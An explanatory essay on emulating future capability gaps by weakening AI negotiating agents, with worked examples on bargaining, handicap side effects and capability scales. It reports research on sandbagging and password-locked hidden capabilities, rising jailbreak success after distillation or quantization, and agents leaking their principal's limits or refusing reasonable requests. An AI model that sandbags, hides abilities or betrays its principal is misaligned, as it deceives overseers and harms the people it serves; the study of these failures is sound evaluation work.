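# Testing weakened AI agents against today's strongest models to stand in for future capability gaps

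## Why weaken an agent to test it against partners that do not exist yet

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, carries it out with software tools and checks the result. Companies already use such agents to deal with outsiders. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu (2026) in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Suppliers can respond with their own agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect an organisation's agents to meet more and more outside agents, including some the organisation doesn't know.

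A careful company tests its agent before relying on it, but only against models that already exist. The agent then stays in use while the agents on the other side improve. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 with a score of 153, two points below the best model that month. By June 2026 the best score was above 162. A company still running its agent on GPT-5.2 could then meet an agent nine points ahead, a gap that tests against December's models would not have covered.

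One way to test how an agent will fare with more capable future partners is to weaken it, or use a smaller version of it, and pair it with a frontier model (one of the most capable models available at the time). The gap between the two then stands in for the gap that will open up later between the full-strength agent and newer models. It is hard to tell whether it is a good stand-in.

### The agent, its principal and its partner

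Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to buy office chairs, giving it a spending limit and telling it to pay as little as possible. The chair maker also has an agent, which has information on what the chairs cost to make and tries to get a high price. The purchasing agent is the agent under test. The firm is its principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The chair maker's agent is its partner, which here means any other party's agent that the agent under test deals with, including one that bargains hard or attacks. The capability gap is the partner's capability minus that of the agent under test, on a stated scale, so it is positive when the partner is stronger.

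In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran bargains much like this one. They gave buyer agents a budget and seller agents a wholesale cost for real products, from electronics to houses. To measure the financial effect of unequal ability, they first had DeepSeek-R1 play both sides, then replaced one side with a weaker model, and compared the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 had paid, while weaker sellers took in 9.5% less on average.

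A principal can lose in ways that don't show in the price. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, borrows five duties from the law on people who act for others: loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Across 17 models, agents breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements. One breach can also wipe out the principal's gain. Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that won 70% of the available gain for its principal, then added one sentence stating the worst terms the agent would accept. The scripted counterparty offered those terms, and the gain fell to zero. An agent that refuses everything is no safer. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes tasks in which the only way to fail is to refuse the principal's reasonable request.

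In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market among the company's staff, people with weaker agents got worse deals and did not notice, so it would be unwise to wait for principals to complain. A fixed list of test questions is also inadequate, because what the chair maker's agent says next depends on what the purchasing agent has just said. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines a "dynamic evaluation" as one in which the situations an AI meets depend on its own behaviour, because its counterparties adapt to it. No existing method meets all of that paper's requirements, but pairing two live agents at least provides a counterparty that responds.

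### Where the design comes from

The idea of using a present gap in ability to study a future one comes from research on supervising AI. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a way to practise supervising models that know more than their supervisors. No model at the time knew more than people on every subject, but on some tasks a model could plausibly do better than most people and worse than specialists. Cotra proposed to "sandwich" the model between those two groups. Non-specialists try to get good work out of the model without the specialists' help, and the specialists then check the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get a model to give only sound health advice, and clinicians judge afterwards whether they succeeded.

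Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered difficult exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read, and could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. An existing answer key took the place of the experts. With the assistant, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. In each of the two tasks, the researchers left out one of the five participants because that person had done better without help than the model did (84% on the exam questions, where the other four averaged 57%). Those two people lacked the gap the experiment was meant to study, in which the model outperforms the unaided person. The same problem can arise with AI agents, so a tester has to measure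 the gap before drawing conclusions from it.

Experiments with people take weeks to set up, so Samuel Bowman asked whether a weaker language model could take the non-expert's place, in which case each trial would take hours. He called this artificial sandwiching. For example, a small model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can take in only a short text might question one that has read the whole document.

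Bowman himself raised the main objection to artificial sandwiching. A small and a large version of the same model differ in ability, but it is not clear that they differ in what they are trying to do. If ability is the only difference, the weak model can succeed by handing the task to the strong one and accepting whatever comes back. That involves no supervision, so it reveals little about supervising a misaligned model, meaning one that does not reliably use its abilities for its users' ends. The experimenter can add a conflict by hand, say by telling the strong model to argue for a wrong answer, but this suits only supervision methods designed for an open opponent. Bowman's answer was to propose artificial sandwiching only as a cheap way to try out methods and discard the bad ones before testing the rest with human participants, with the human experiments remaining the priority.

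The substitution has since become a standard tool. In later work on supervising stronger models, Ansh recommends using a weaker model as a proxy for the human when researchers can assume that the strong model is not scheming against them. Otherwise, Ansh wants a separate team to build copies of the strong model that try to defeat the method.

Like artificial sandwiching, the purchasing agent test pairs a weak model with a strong one, but here the weak model does not supervise the strong one. The purchasing agent is the weak model, and the strong model works for the chair maker. Handing the task to the stronger model is the easy way out in artificial sandwiching, but in this test it would let the seller set the price. The buyer and seller already have conflicting interests, so the tester does not need to invent a conflict.

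So most of the objection no longer holds, but part of it does. A seller's agent today may push for a high price but be unwilling to lie about its stock. Next year's agent may be willing to lie, or it may have more scruples than today's. Weakening the buyer does not reproduce such changes in propensity, which is what a model tends to do as distinct from what it is able to do.

A sandwiching experiment also measures success differently, by how close the non-experts come to the experts' answer, whereas this test measures what the weaker agent's principal loses. The experimenter can calculate the part of that loss due to price without experts, having set the seller's cost and the buyer's limit and so knowing how much money was at stake.

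### What the tester measures and what the tester wants to know

To state the inference exactly, let *a* be the capability of the agent under test and *p* the capability of its partner, measured on the same scale. Let L(*a*, *p*) be the principal's expected loss, meaning the average over many bargains between the two agents. The tester has to choose a baseline that counts as no loss. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used the price that two equally strong agents arrive at.

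Now suppose that partners will improve by an amount *d*. The principal would like to know L(*a*, *p* + *d*), the loss when the agent as it is now meets one of those better partners. Nobody can measure that today. What a tester can do is lower the agent's capability by *d* and measure L(*a* − *d*, *p*). Whatever the tester does to lower it, such as choosing a smaller model or allowing less time to reason, is the handicap, and the gap that results is the emulated gap. It has the same size as the future one, *p* + *d* − *a*. The equal-gap assumption is that the losses are the same too:

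L(*a*, *p* + *d*) = L(*a* − *d*, *p*)

If both agents improve by the same amount, the principal's loss does not change. If that is true at every level of capability, the loss depends only on the difference *p* − *a*.

Suppose, for example, that the purchasing agent and the best seller's agent both score 100 today, and that sellers' agents will score 110 next year.

| Purchasing agent | Seller's agent | Gap | Average price of an order | Possible today? |
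|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | $1,000 | Yes |
| 90, after the handicap | 100 | 10 | $1,030 | Yes |
| 100 | 110 | 10 | $1,030, if the equal-gap assumption holds | No |

The tester runs the first two pairings, finds that the handicap costs the principal $30 an order, and forecasts the same loss against next year's sellers. That forecast is a false alarm if next year's price turns out to be $1,005 and, worse, falsely reassuring if it turns out to be $1,080.

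Real figures from Liang and Xu, who had models bargain over a supply contract, fit the same pattern. When GPT-5.2 played both buyer and seller, the buyer got 37.9% of the joint gain. When the smaller GPT-5-mini was the buyer against the same seller, its share was 35.2%. The two models are about seven points apart on Epoch AI's index, so under the equal-gap assumption, a GPT-5.2 buyer should also get about 35% against a seller seven points above it. This is the kind of forecast that a test with a weakened agent produces, though Liang and Xu did not set out to make it, and a difference of under three percentage points is a thin basis for one.

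The claim is sound only if the handicap changes only the agent's capability, the capability gap causes the loss, and equal gaps have equal effects.

Weakening an agent can easily change more than its capability. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its principal's budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The small model may have been worse at arithmetic. It may also have followed instructions less closely or been keener to close a deal, which is a propensity rather than a capability. A tester who swaps a large model for a small one introduces all these differences at once, but the agent the principal will use next year will have none of them.

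Even a clean handicap can produce losses that have little to do with the partner. A weakened purchasing agent might add up an order wrongly and overpay any seller, strong or weak. If the loss depended only on the agent's capability, better partners would not increase it and L(*a*, *p* + *d*) would equal L(*a*, *p*), but a tester would still measure the weakened agent's larger loss and wrongly attribute it to the gap. Results also depend on which company made the model. When Liang and Xu had each model bargain with a copy of itself, so that the gap was zero, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's most capable model was the weakest seller against the top models of the other two companies, keeping 27% of the gain.

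The equal-gap assumption could fail in either direction. A purchasing agent above a certain level may check every figure in a contract correctly, so that even a much stronger seller cannot profit from its arithmetic. But two very capable agents may bargain over delivery terms, penalties and renewal clauses that weaker models never bring up, and each added clause gives the stronger agent another chance to gain. Liang and Xu's self-play results hint that whether the assumption holds depends on the model family. With the gap always at zero, the buyer's share stayed between 38 and 42% across OpenAI's weaker and stronger models, but ranged from 53 to 91% across Alibaba's.

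## Ways to weaken the agent, and what each one changes besides capability

A tester can weaken the purchasing agent in six main ways: run it on a smaller model from the same family, run it on an older model, allow it less reasoning, take away some of its memory or tools, compress its model, or tell it to do badly. All six can lower its scores, but they also have side effects. A weakened agent may refuse fewer improper requests, concede more when bargaining, or run out of tokens before it finishes its answer.

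### Smaller and older models

A model ladder is a set of models from one family and generation that differ mainly in size or capability. Switching the purchasing agent to the next weaker model reduces most kinds of knowledge and skill, while its instructions, tools, memory and spending limit stay the same. This is a reasonable imitation of the future gap, since a seller's newer agent will probably be better at many things at once. But the tester can't adjust the gap finely, because a family may have only three or four sizes, and the step between two of them may be bigger than the tester wants.

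A smaller model from the same family can also lose one skill entirely while keeping others. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, compared two versions of Bielik, a Polish model, with 11 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Its developers had made the smaller version by cutting parts out of the larger one and training the remainder to imitate it. In one group of tasks, a tool listed nearby cities without sorting them by distance, and the agent had instructions to use the first one. The larger model solved all six tasks and the smaller one solved none. A purchasing agent with a similar weakness might misread every price list and lose far more than its overall score would suggest.

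Small models differ in propensity too. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies agents that could help one another without losing anything themselves. GPT-4.1-mini did badly mainly because it was incompetent, and it rarely defected outright (0.3%). GPT-5-mini started to use the language of trade, although the task involved no market or money. A tester could have picked either model as the weak agent, and the choice would have changed the kind of failure they saw.

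Developers often make small models by distillation, training a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used only harmless examples to distill larger models into three small models that already refused most harmful requests. The students became more useful but less safe. For Google's Gemma 2B, the usefulness score rose from 22 to 30, while the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a model to do something it should refuse, rose from 16% to 51% on one benchmark. With the training text in a different format, that rate rose by only three percentage points, but most of the gain in usefulness disappeared. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026),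 even distillation meant to protect small models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) made them less safe.

Size alone is a poor guide to safety. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, attacked 32 open models and found that larger models were more vulnerable in most families, though not in Gemma's. In one test, 58.6% of attempts succeeded against a distilled version of Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 7.9% against the original. So a tester has to measure refusals for every model used. These benchmarks cover harmful requests from users, and an agent that refuses fewer of those won't necessarily reveal its principal's price limit, but the two tendencies may be related.

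Using an older model imitates the future gap most directly. Next year, today's purchasing agent will be an old model facing newer ones, and running last year's model against today's sellers recreates that situation now. But developers change their safety training between generations. In the same tests, a Mistral model from December 2025 had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than one from September 2023, and Qwen and GLM models also improved. However, three models from the second half of 2025 were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B, which was over a year old. If the older agent loses money because a seller can manipulate it in ways that no longer work, the forecast for today's agent will be too pessimistic.

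### Cutting the reasoning budget

Many current models reason at length before they answer, often out of the user's sight. A tester can shorten this reasoning with an effort setting or a cap in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model keeps all its knowledge and training, so the emulated gap resembles one in which the seller can pay for its agent to think longer. The effects don't follow the size of the cut very closely, although this ought to be the easiest handicap to adjust, since a cap can take any value.

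*SANZARU* (Li, An and Du, 2026) measured the effect in a cooperative game about defusing a bomb. One agent sees the bomb but cannot hear, another holds the manual but can communicate only by gestures, and a third can cut the wires but cannot see. A team loses if it takes a wrong action or runs out of rounds. Teams of Qwen-3.8-Flash played the same 216 games at each of three levels of reasoning.

| Reasoning | Success rate | Games lost by running out of time | Games lost by a wrong action |
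|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 20.4% | 75 | 97 |
| Capped at 4,096 tokens | 30.6% | 41 | 109 |
| No cap | 59.7% | 60 | 27 |

Going from no reasoning to capped reasoning mostly got more teams to act. Timeouts, or games in which nobody acts, fell from 71 to 36, while wrong actions rose slightly. Removing the cap cut wrong actions by three quarters, but timeouts rose again. A tester who weakens an agent makes these changes in reverse, so capping its reasoning adds wrong actions, and then switching reasoning off adds timeouts. For the purchasing agent, a wrong action might be an order at a bad price, while a timeout would mean no chairs. A success rate alone wouldn't show this difference. However, all three agents on a team had the same setting, so the experiment doesn't show how one weakened agent fares with a stronger partner.

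A cap also has no effect if the agent never reaches it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) compared budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The model used a median of 420 tokens per turn with the larger budget and 387 with the smaller, and the researchers ended up treating the two settings as repeated samples of one model. Testers can check for this by logging the tokens the agent actually uses.

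Even a cut in reasoning effort that changes the agent's behavior may not weaken it at the task being tested. In 720 bargaining runs with GPT-5.2, Liang and Xu found that negotiations took an average of 2.95 rounds at low effort and 2.53 at high effort. But every run ended in a deal, and effort had no significant effect on the joint gain or on how the two sides divided it. Lowering effort in that task might therefore leave a tester with no capability gap to study.

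Turning reasoning off can even improve an agent's results. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), agents filled a shopping basket within a budget, using coupons. Most did better with reasoning on, but Qwen3.6-27B solved fewer tasks. With reasoning on, it used the calculator 1.19 times on average, down from 4.21, and made more arithmetic errors.

Reasoning may also affect how generous an agent is. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length, cooperated less than GPT-4o, which does not, in three standard games about sharing and cooperation. Similarly, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that in games where players pay into a common fund, reasoning models more often kept their money and let the others contribute. The models in these studies are now old, and most of the evidence compares different models, so something other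 than reasoning may explain it. If reasoning is the cause, cutting it makes the purchasing agent a more generous bargainer as well as a less able one, and the firm's loss will overstate the effect of the capability gap.

Switching reasoning on or off can also change how often a model refuses. When Li and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, the share of unsafe responses on one benchmark rose from 7.0% to 21.9%, partly because they counted unsafe text in the reasoning.

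### Empty replies recorded as moves

A length limit can stop a model from answering at all. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, describe how this spoiled the first version of their study. They had seven models play 1,855 games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

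The researchers limited every reply to 1,024 tokens, including hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, often reached the limit before writing any of its answer. The parser, which extracts a move from each reply, recorded empty replies as defections. It did this for 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves, or 78%.

The other models cooperated about nine times in ten, so an opponent that kept defecting beat them easily. None of the models with valid replies even drew against it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing", but withdrew the claim after they checked the raw transcripts and found the empty replies.

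The same fault affected the other games. In a sealed-bid auction, the parser's default happened to be the theoretically ideal bid, so Kimi K2 appeared to bid almost perfectly although 89% of its replies were unusable. The parser's moves also distorted the ratings of models that had answered properly. Those models gained 43 to 176 points in a bluffing game, through easy wins over opponents whose moves came from the parser, and lost 116 to 144 points in the prisoner's dilemma.

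Let *v* be the share of an agent's replies that are valid, and *c* the share of valid replies that cooperate. If the parser records every invalid reply as a defection, the recorded cooperation rate is *v* × *c* rather than *c*. With 22% of its replies valid, Kimi K2 could not have scored above 22%, even if every valid reply had been cooperative.

This is a particular danger when the token limit is itself the handicap. The tighter the limit, the more replies come back empty and the more moves the parser fills in. Recorded behaviour then changes steadily with the handicap even if the agent's real choices do not, which looks like an effect of the capability gap. The direction of the change depends on the parser's default. The weakened purchasing agent will seem easy to exploit if the tester's program treats an empty reply as acceptance of the seller's last offer, and firm if the program treats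 it as a rejection.

A tester should therefore count valid replies before interpreting any behaviour. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now accept a move only if the recorded action matches the one in the raw reply, and they drop a model's results for a type of game if fewer than half its moves pass. Checking only for empty replies would miss other failures. In a game about giving clues, Gemini 2.5 Flash never returned an empty reply, but many of its answers broke off early and the parser overwrote 62.5% of its moves. Each model also needs to be checked in each type of game, since 86% of GPT-5-mini's replies were empty in the bluffing game but only 1% in the prisoner's dilemma.

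The check can also mark correct work as a failure. Prejzner found cases in which an agent took the right steps and reached the right number, but failed because it returned the number in the wrong format.

Discarding the invalid replies only partly solves the problem. An agent is more likely to run out of tokens on hard decisions than on easy ones, so the remaining replies may make it look better than it is. Capping the reasoning separately and leaving enough room for the answer is safer. The tester can then report the share of valid replies at each level of the handicap.

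### Taking away memory or tools

A tester can also show the agent only the last few messages of a negotiation, without changing the model or its reasoning. The resulting gap resembles one where the seller's agent has better supporting software or a fuller record of past dealings. The tester can vary the number of messages one at a time, but performance tends to drop suddenly, when the agent can no longer see a fact it needs.

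In one family of puzzles in Sanzaru, a light flashes a sequence of colours, and the agents must count the flashes of one colour while seeing only the last three rounds. Li and colleagues gave a single GPT-5.6-Luna agent the view of the bomb, the manual and the cutters, so that it had nobody to coordinate with. It won at least 96% of the standard games in each of the other six families, but only 44% in this one. In every game it lost, it never had the full count. It could have kept the running total in view by repeating it in its own messages, so the three-round limit would hardly affect an agent that takes good notes.

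Removing tools has similarly uneven effects, because some agents rely on them more than others. The Qwen3.6-27B shopping agent used its calculator about four times on average with reasoning off, so removing the calculator would probably lower its performance more in that setting than with reasoning on.

### Compressing or pruning the model

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights (its parameters) so that each takes fewer bits to store. Pruning sets some weights to zero. People use both to run models on cheaper hardware. The tester needs access to the weights, which rules out most frontier models. The agent keeps its instructions, tools and memory, but every part of the model becomes less exact.

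Compression is a hard handicap to adjust. Prejzner ran the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model as an agent at six levels of precision. It solved 54 of 67 tasks at 8 bits, 48 at 3 bits and 3 at 2 bits, so there is little room between a slight handicap and collapse. The two other models also collapsed between 3 and 2 bits, but the models failed in different ways. At 2 bits, the 11-billion-parameter Bielik mostly made up an answer at the first step, while the 7-billion-parameter Bielik continued for a median of 9,100 tokens and still failed.

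Compression can also weaken safety training while largely preserving general ability. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama 3.1-8B to 4 bits by several methods. With one of the better existing methods, average accuracy on general tasks fell from 68.0 to 64.6%, while accuracy on a safety test fell from 62.6 to 54.9%. The model had scored 50.3% on that test before its developer fine-tuned it, so compression removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Their own method, designed to preserve safety, avoided much of this loss and kept the score at 60.1%.

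Compressing a model can make it refuse fewer harmful requests without lowering its scores on the usual quality measures. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and compression method. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, the refusal rate of a compressed Llama 3.2-1B fell by 68 points even though its score on a quality measure rose by eight. Milder compression, to 5 bits or more, changed refusal rates by less than three points.

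Quantization can affect bias as well as refusals. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that, after quantization to 3 bits, models gave biased answers on 6 to 21% of the test items they had previously answered without bias. A standard measure of how well a model predicts text worsened by less than 11% for the most resilient model.

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested pruning on six models with 100 harmful prompts. After 20% of the weights were set to zero, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 14 prompts it had refused before, and Llama-3.1-8B with four. These figures are rough, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for words such as "sorry". Most of the models in these compression studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and compression may weaken safety training less in larger ones. Still, a tester who picks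 a compressed agent for its capability score may also get one with weaker safety training.

Compression is also an unrealistic handicap unless the firm plans to run a compressed agent anyway. Better sellers will not make the purchasing agent's parameters less precise.

### Telling the agent to do badly

The easiest way to weaken an agent is to give it an instruction such as "negotiate like a much less capable model". This works with any model, but the model keeps all its abilities, including the one the tester wanted to remove. Deliberately underperforming in a test is called sandbagging.

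Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that a model's ability survives instructions to answer wrongly. They added random noise to models' weights, which normally makes a model worse. But in models told to answer wrongly, a suitable amount of noise often disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the knowledge, and the score went up. On school science questions, when Phi-3-medium was told to fail, its best noisy version scored ten times as high as the noise-free version. Under ordinary instructions, noise improved the same model's score by at most about 3%.

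Training a model to underperform doesn't solve this. Tice and colleagues also tested models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Adding noise to one of these models tripled its score on a test of hazardous knowledge when the prompt didn't contain the password.

An agent told to bargain badly may still understand exactly what the seller is doing, while a less capable agent may not notice the tactic. Both could get the same score on a quiz and then behave quite differently over a long negotiation, in which the instructed agent might recognise a trap or stop pretending. The test is also meant to measure how well the agent serves its principal, so telling it to serve the principal badly interferes with the result.

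The size of the handicap is also hard to control through wording. When Li and colleagues gave teams of GPT-5.6-Luna a detailed playbook meant to help them defuse the bomb, the teams' success rate fell from 40.7% to 20.8%.

### Choosing a handicap

| Handicap | What it removes | How finely it adjusts | Future gap it resembles | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model of the same generation | Knowledge and skill of most kinds | A few sizes | Partners with more general ability | Total loss of some skills; fewer refusals in some distilled models |
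| Older model | Knowledge, skill and the benefits of newer training | One step per release | An agent that stays in use while partners improve | Older safety training |
| Less reasoning | Planning and checking | By the token, if the agent reaches the cap | Partners that can afford to reason for longer | Different kinds of failure; empty replies; possibly more generosity |
| Less memory or fewer tools | Particular facts or functions | By the message or tool | Partners with better software or records | Sudden failures on tasks that need the missing item |
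| Compressed or pruned weights | Numerical precision or parts of the model | Several levels, with a sudden collapse | None, unless the agent will run compressed | Fewer refusals, sometimes with no drop in quality |
| Instruction or training to underperform | Nothing; the ability remains | Unreliably | None | An agent that works against its principal on purpose |

The model ladder is the best choice for the main handicap because it lowers many abilities together, just as better partners will exceed the agent in many abilities. An older model does this too, but a change of generation usually brings more changes in training. Developers also retire old models, including two of the seven in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's games so far. The tester should avoid distilled models where possible and check refusals on each rung.

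A reasoning cut makes a good second handicap because its side effects differ from those of a smaller model. It leaves the weights alone, so it cannot erode safety training as distillation can, and it keeps the model that the firm intends to use. Suppose that a smaller model and a reasoning cut each put the purchasing agent ten points behind the seller's agent. If the firm pays about $30 more per order in both cases, the capability gap is a likely cause. If it pays $30 more with the smaller model but only $5 more with the reasoning cut, then either something else about the smaller model caused part of the loss, or the two weakened agents differ in bargaining skills that the overall score doesn't measure. Similar losses wouldn't prove that the gap is the cause, since both handicaps could make the agent too generous, and they are weak evidence unless both agents returned valid replies at about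 the same rate.

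## Measuring the gap and matching it to a future date

Suppose the purchasing agent normally runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the tester weakens it by switching to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The tester needs to know how large that handicap is and how long sellers' agents will take to improve by the same amount. Three common scales measure this kind of gap: log-odds on a benchmark, chess-style ratings, and an index that merges many benchmarks. The index is the easiest to convert into a date because it has a published trend.

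### Log-odds of benchmark scores

The simplest measure of the gap is the difference between two models' scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Epoch AI's model pages list 71% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 86% for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference of 15 percentage points. But a one-point gain is a bigger improvement near the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 51% removes one in fifty of a model's errors, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. If both models score close to 100%, the difference in percentage points will be tiny even when one is much better.

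Log-odds correct for this. If *s* is the score as a fraction, then

logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The gap is the stronger model's logit minus the weaker model's.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 1 | 0.04 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 71% (Haiku 4.5, GPQA Diamond) | 86% (Opus 4.5) | 15 | 0.92 |
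| 84% | 99% | 15 | 2.94 |
| 13% (Haiku 4.5, SimpleQA Verified) | 46% (Opus 4.5) | 33 | 1.74 |

Log-odds can't make an easy test informative, though. On a test of 100 questions, 98% and 99% differ by one answer, which could be luck, and the log-odds of a perfect score are infinite. Benchmarks on which both models score somewhere in the middle are better. The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. Between the two Claude models, it is nearly twice as large on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, as on GPQA Diamond.

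### Ratings from head-to-head results

The Elo system, invented for chess, rates players by their results against one another. A player with a lead of *D* points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, publishes ratings of this type. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from 11 November 2026 of 1502 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1318 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which was then almost two years old. By the formula, a 184-point lead gives an expected score of 74%, so voters would prefer the older model's answer about a quarter of the time.

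An Elo rating measures skill only at the contest it is based on, so a rating based on votes doesn't measure how well an agent buys chairs. A tester could instead rate agents on bargains, counting the side with the larger share of the gain as the winner. Those bargains have to be separate from the ones used to measure the firm's losses. Otherwise the gap and the losses would be calculated from the same data, and they would be correlated even if the gap had no effect on losses.

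### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from a formula used in educational testing, where students may sit exams of different difficulty. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* page explains, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *B* and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *B*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark results, then sets the scale, which has no maximum, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability is 130 and GPT-5's is 150.

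Rearranging the formula gives α(*C* − *B*) as the logit of the expected score, so the log-odds gap between two models on a benchmark is the benchmark's slope, α, times their gap on the index. A seven-point gap on the index should produce a log-odds gap of 0.56 on WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08, and 1.47 on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test with a slope of 0.21. This is one reason the two Claude models can be much further apart on one benchmark than on another.

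For a handicap that has no published score, such as a cap on reasoning, a tester needs to rearrange the formula, which gives the weakened agent's capability as *B* + logit(*s*)/α. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4, so an agent that scores 25% on it has a capability of 145.4 − 1.10/0.21, or about 140. A single benchmark is too noisy to rely on. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90%.

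Index scores also change when Epoch AI refits the data, even for models with no new results. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Haiku 4.5 scored 143.0 and Opus 4.5 scored 150.0, a gap of seven points. Their pages now show 143 and 152, a gap of nine. Testers should take both scores from the same date. Developers can also train their models to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, an open-weight model used as the weak agent may be further behind than its score suggests.

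### From points to months

If the handicap lowers the agent's score by *d* points and the best score rises by *r* points a year, partners will need 12 × *d*/*r* months to improve by as much as the agent got worse. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, switching from Opus 4.5 to Haiku 4.5 represents six months of progress using the September scores and almost eight using the later ones.

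The calculation uses the handicap, not the whole gap between the weakened agent and its partner. The best score on Epoch AI's model pages is 173, which is 30 points above Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.5 is already 21 points behind that best model, so only the remaining nine points represent future progress. The handicap equals the whole gap when the full-strength agent scores the same as the best partner. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out in November 2026. If a firm's agent runs on that model, and the tester weakens it to 160 and pairs it with the full-strength version, the test emulates a gap of 14 points, or about one year of progress.

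That year could easily be wrong, because progress may not continue on its trend. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and it may be speeding up again. The best score rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November, a rate of about 28 points a year. Five months is too short to establish a new trend, and the two scores come from different fits of the index, but at that rate every handicap would represent half as much time.

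Progress could also slow for a while. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, reaches 168.0 on 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range. If it was an unusually good release and later models fall back to the line, partners will take longer to get 14 points ahead of it.

| What happens after November 2026 | When the best partner reaches 188 |
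|---|---|
| The best score rises from 174 by 28 points a year | May 2027 |
| The best score rises from 174 by 14 points a year | November 2027 |
| The best score returns to the trend line | April 2028 |

So the same test could describe the sellers the firm will meet in six months or in seventeen. To decide when to test again, the firm should use the earliest of these dates.

### General scores and skill at dealing with other agents

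A model can top the index and still do a particular job badly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The purchasing agent's job is to deal with other agents, but most benchmarks in the index don't involve another agent.

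GENSTRAT measures something closer to that job. The program generates new card games in which two players bet against each other without seeing all the cards. In one game, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight, can peek at an opponent's card at the risk of paying a chip, and loses three points for every king in the final hand. Because the games are new, a model can't have memorised how to play them. Shadarevian and colleagues selected 50 varied games and had twelve models play over 40,000 matches. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so neither had better cards overall. Unreadable replies, which can ruin this sort of study, accounted for at most 0.33% of any model's moves.

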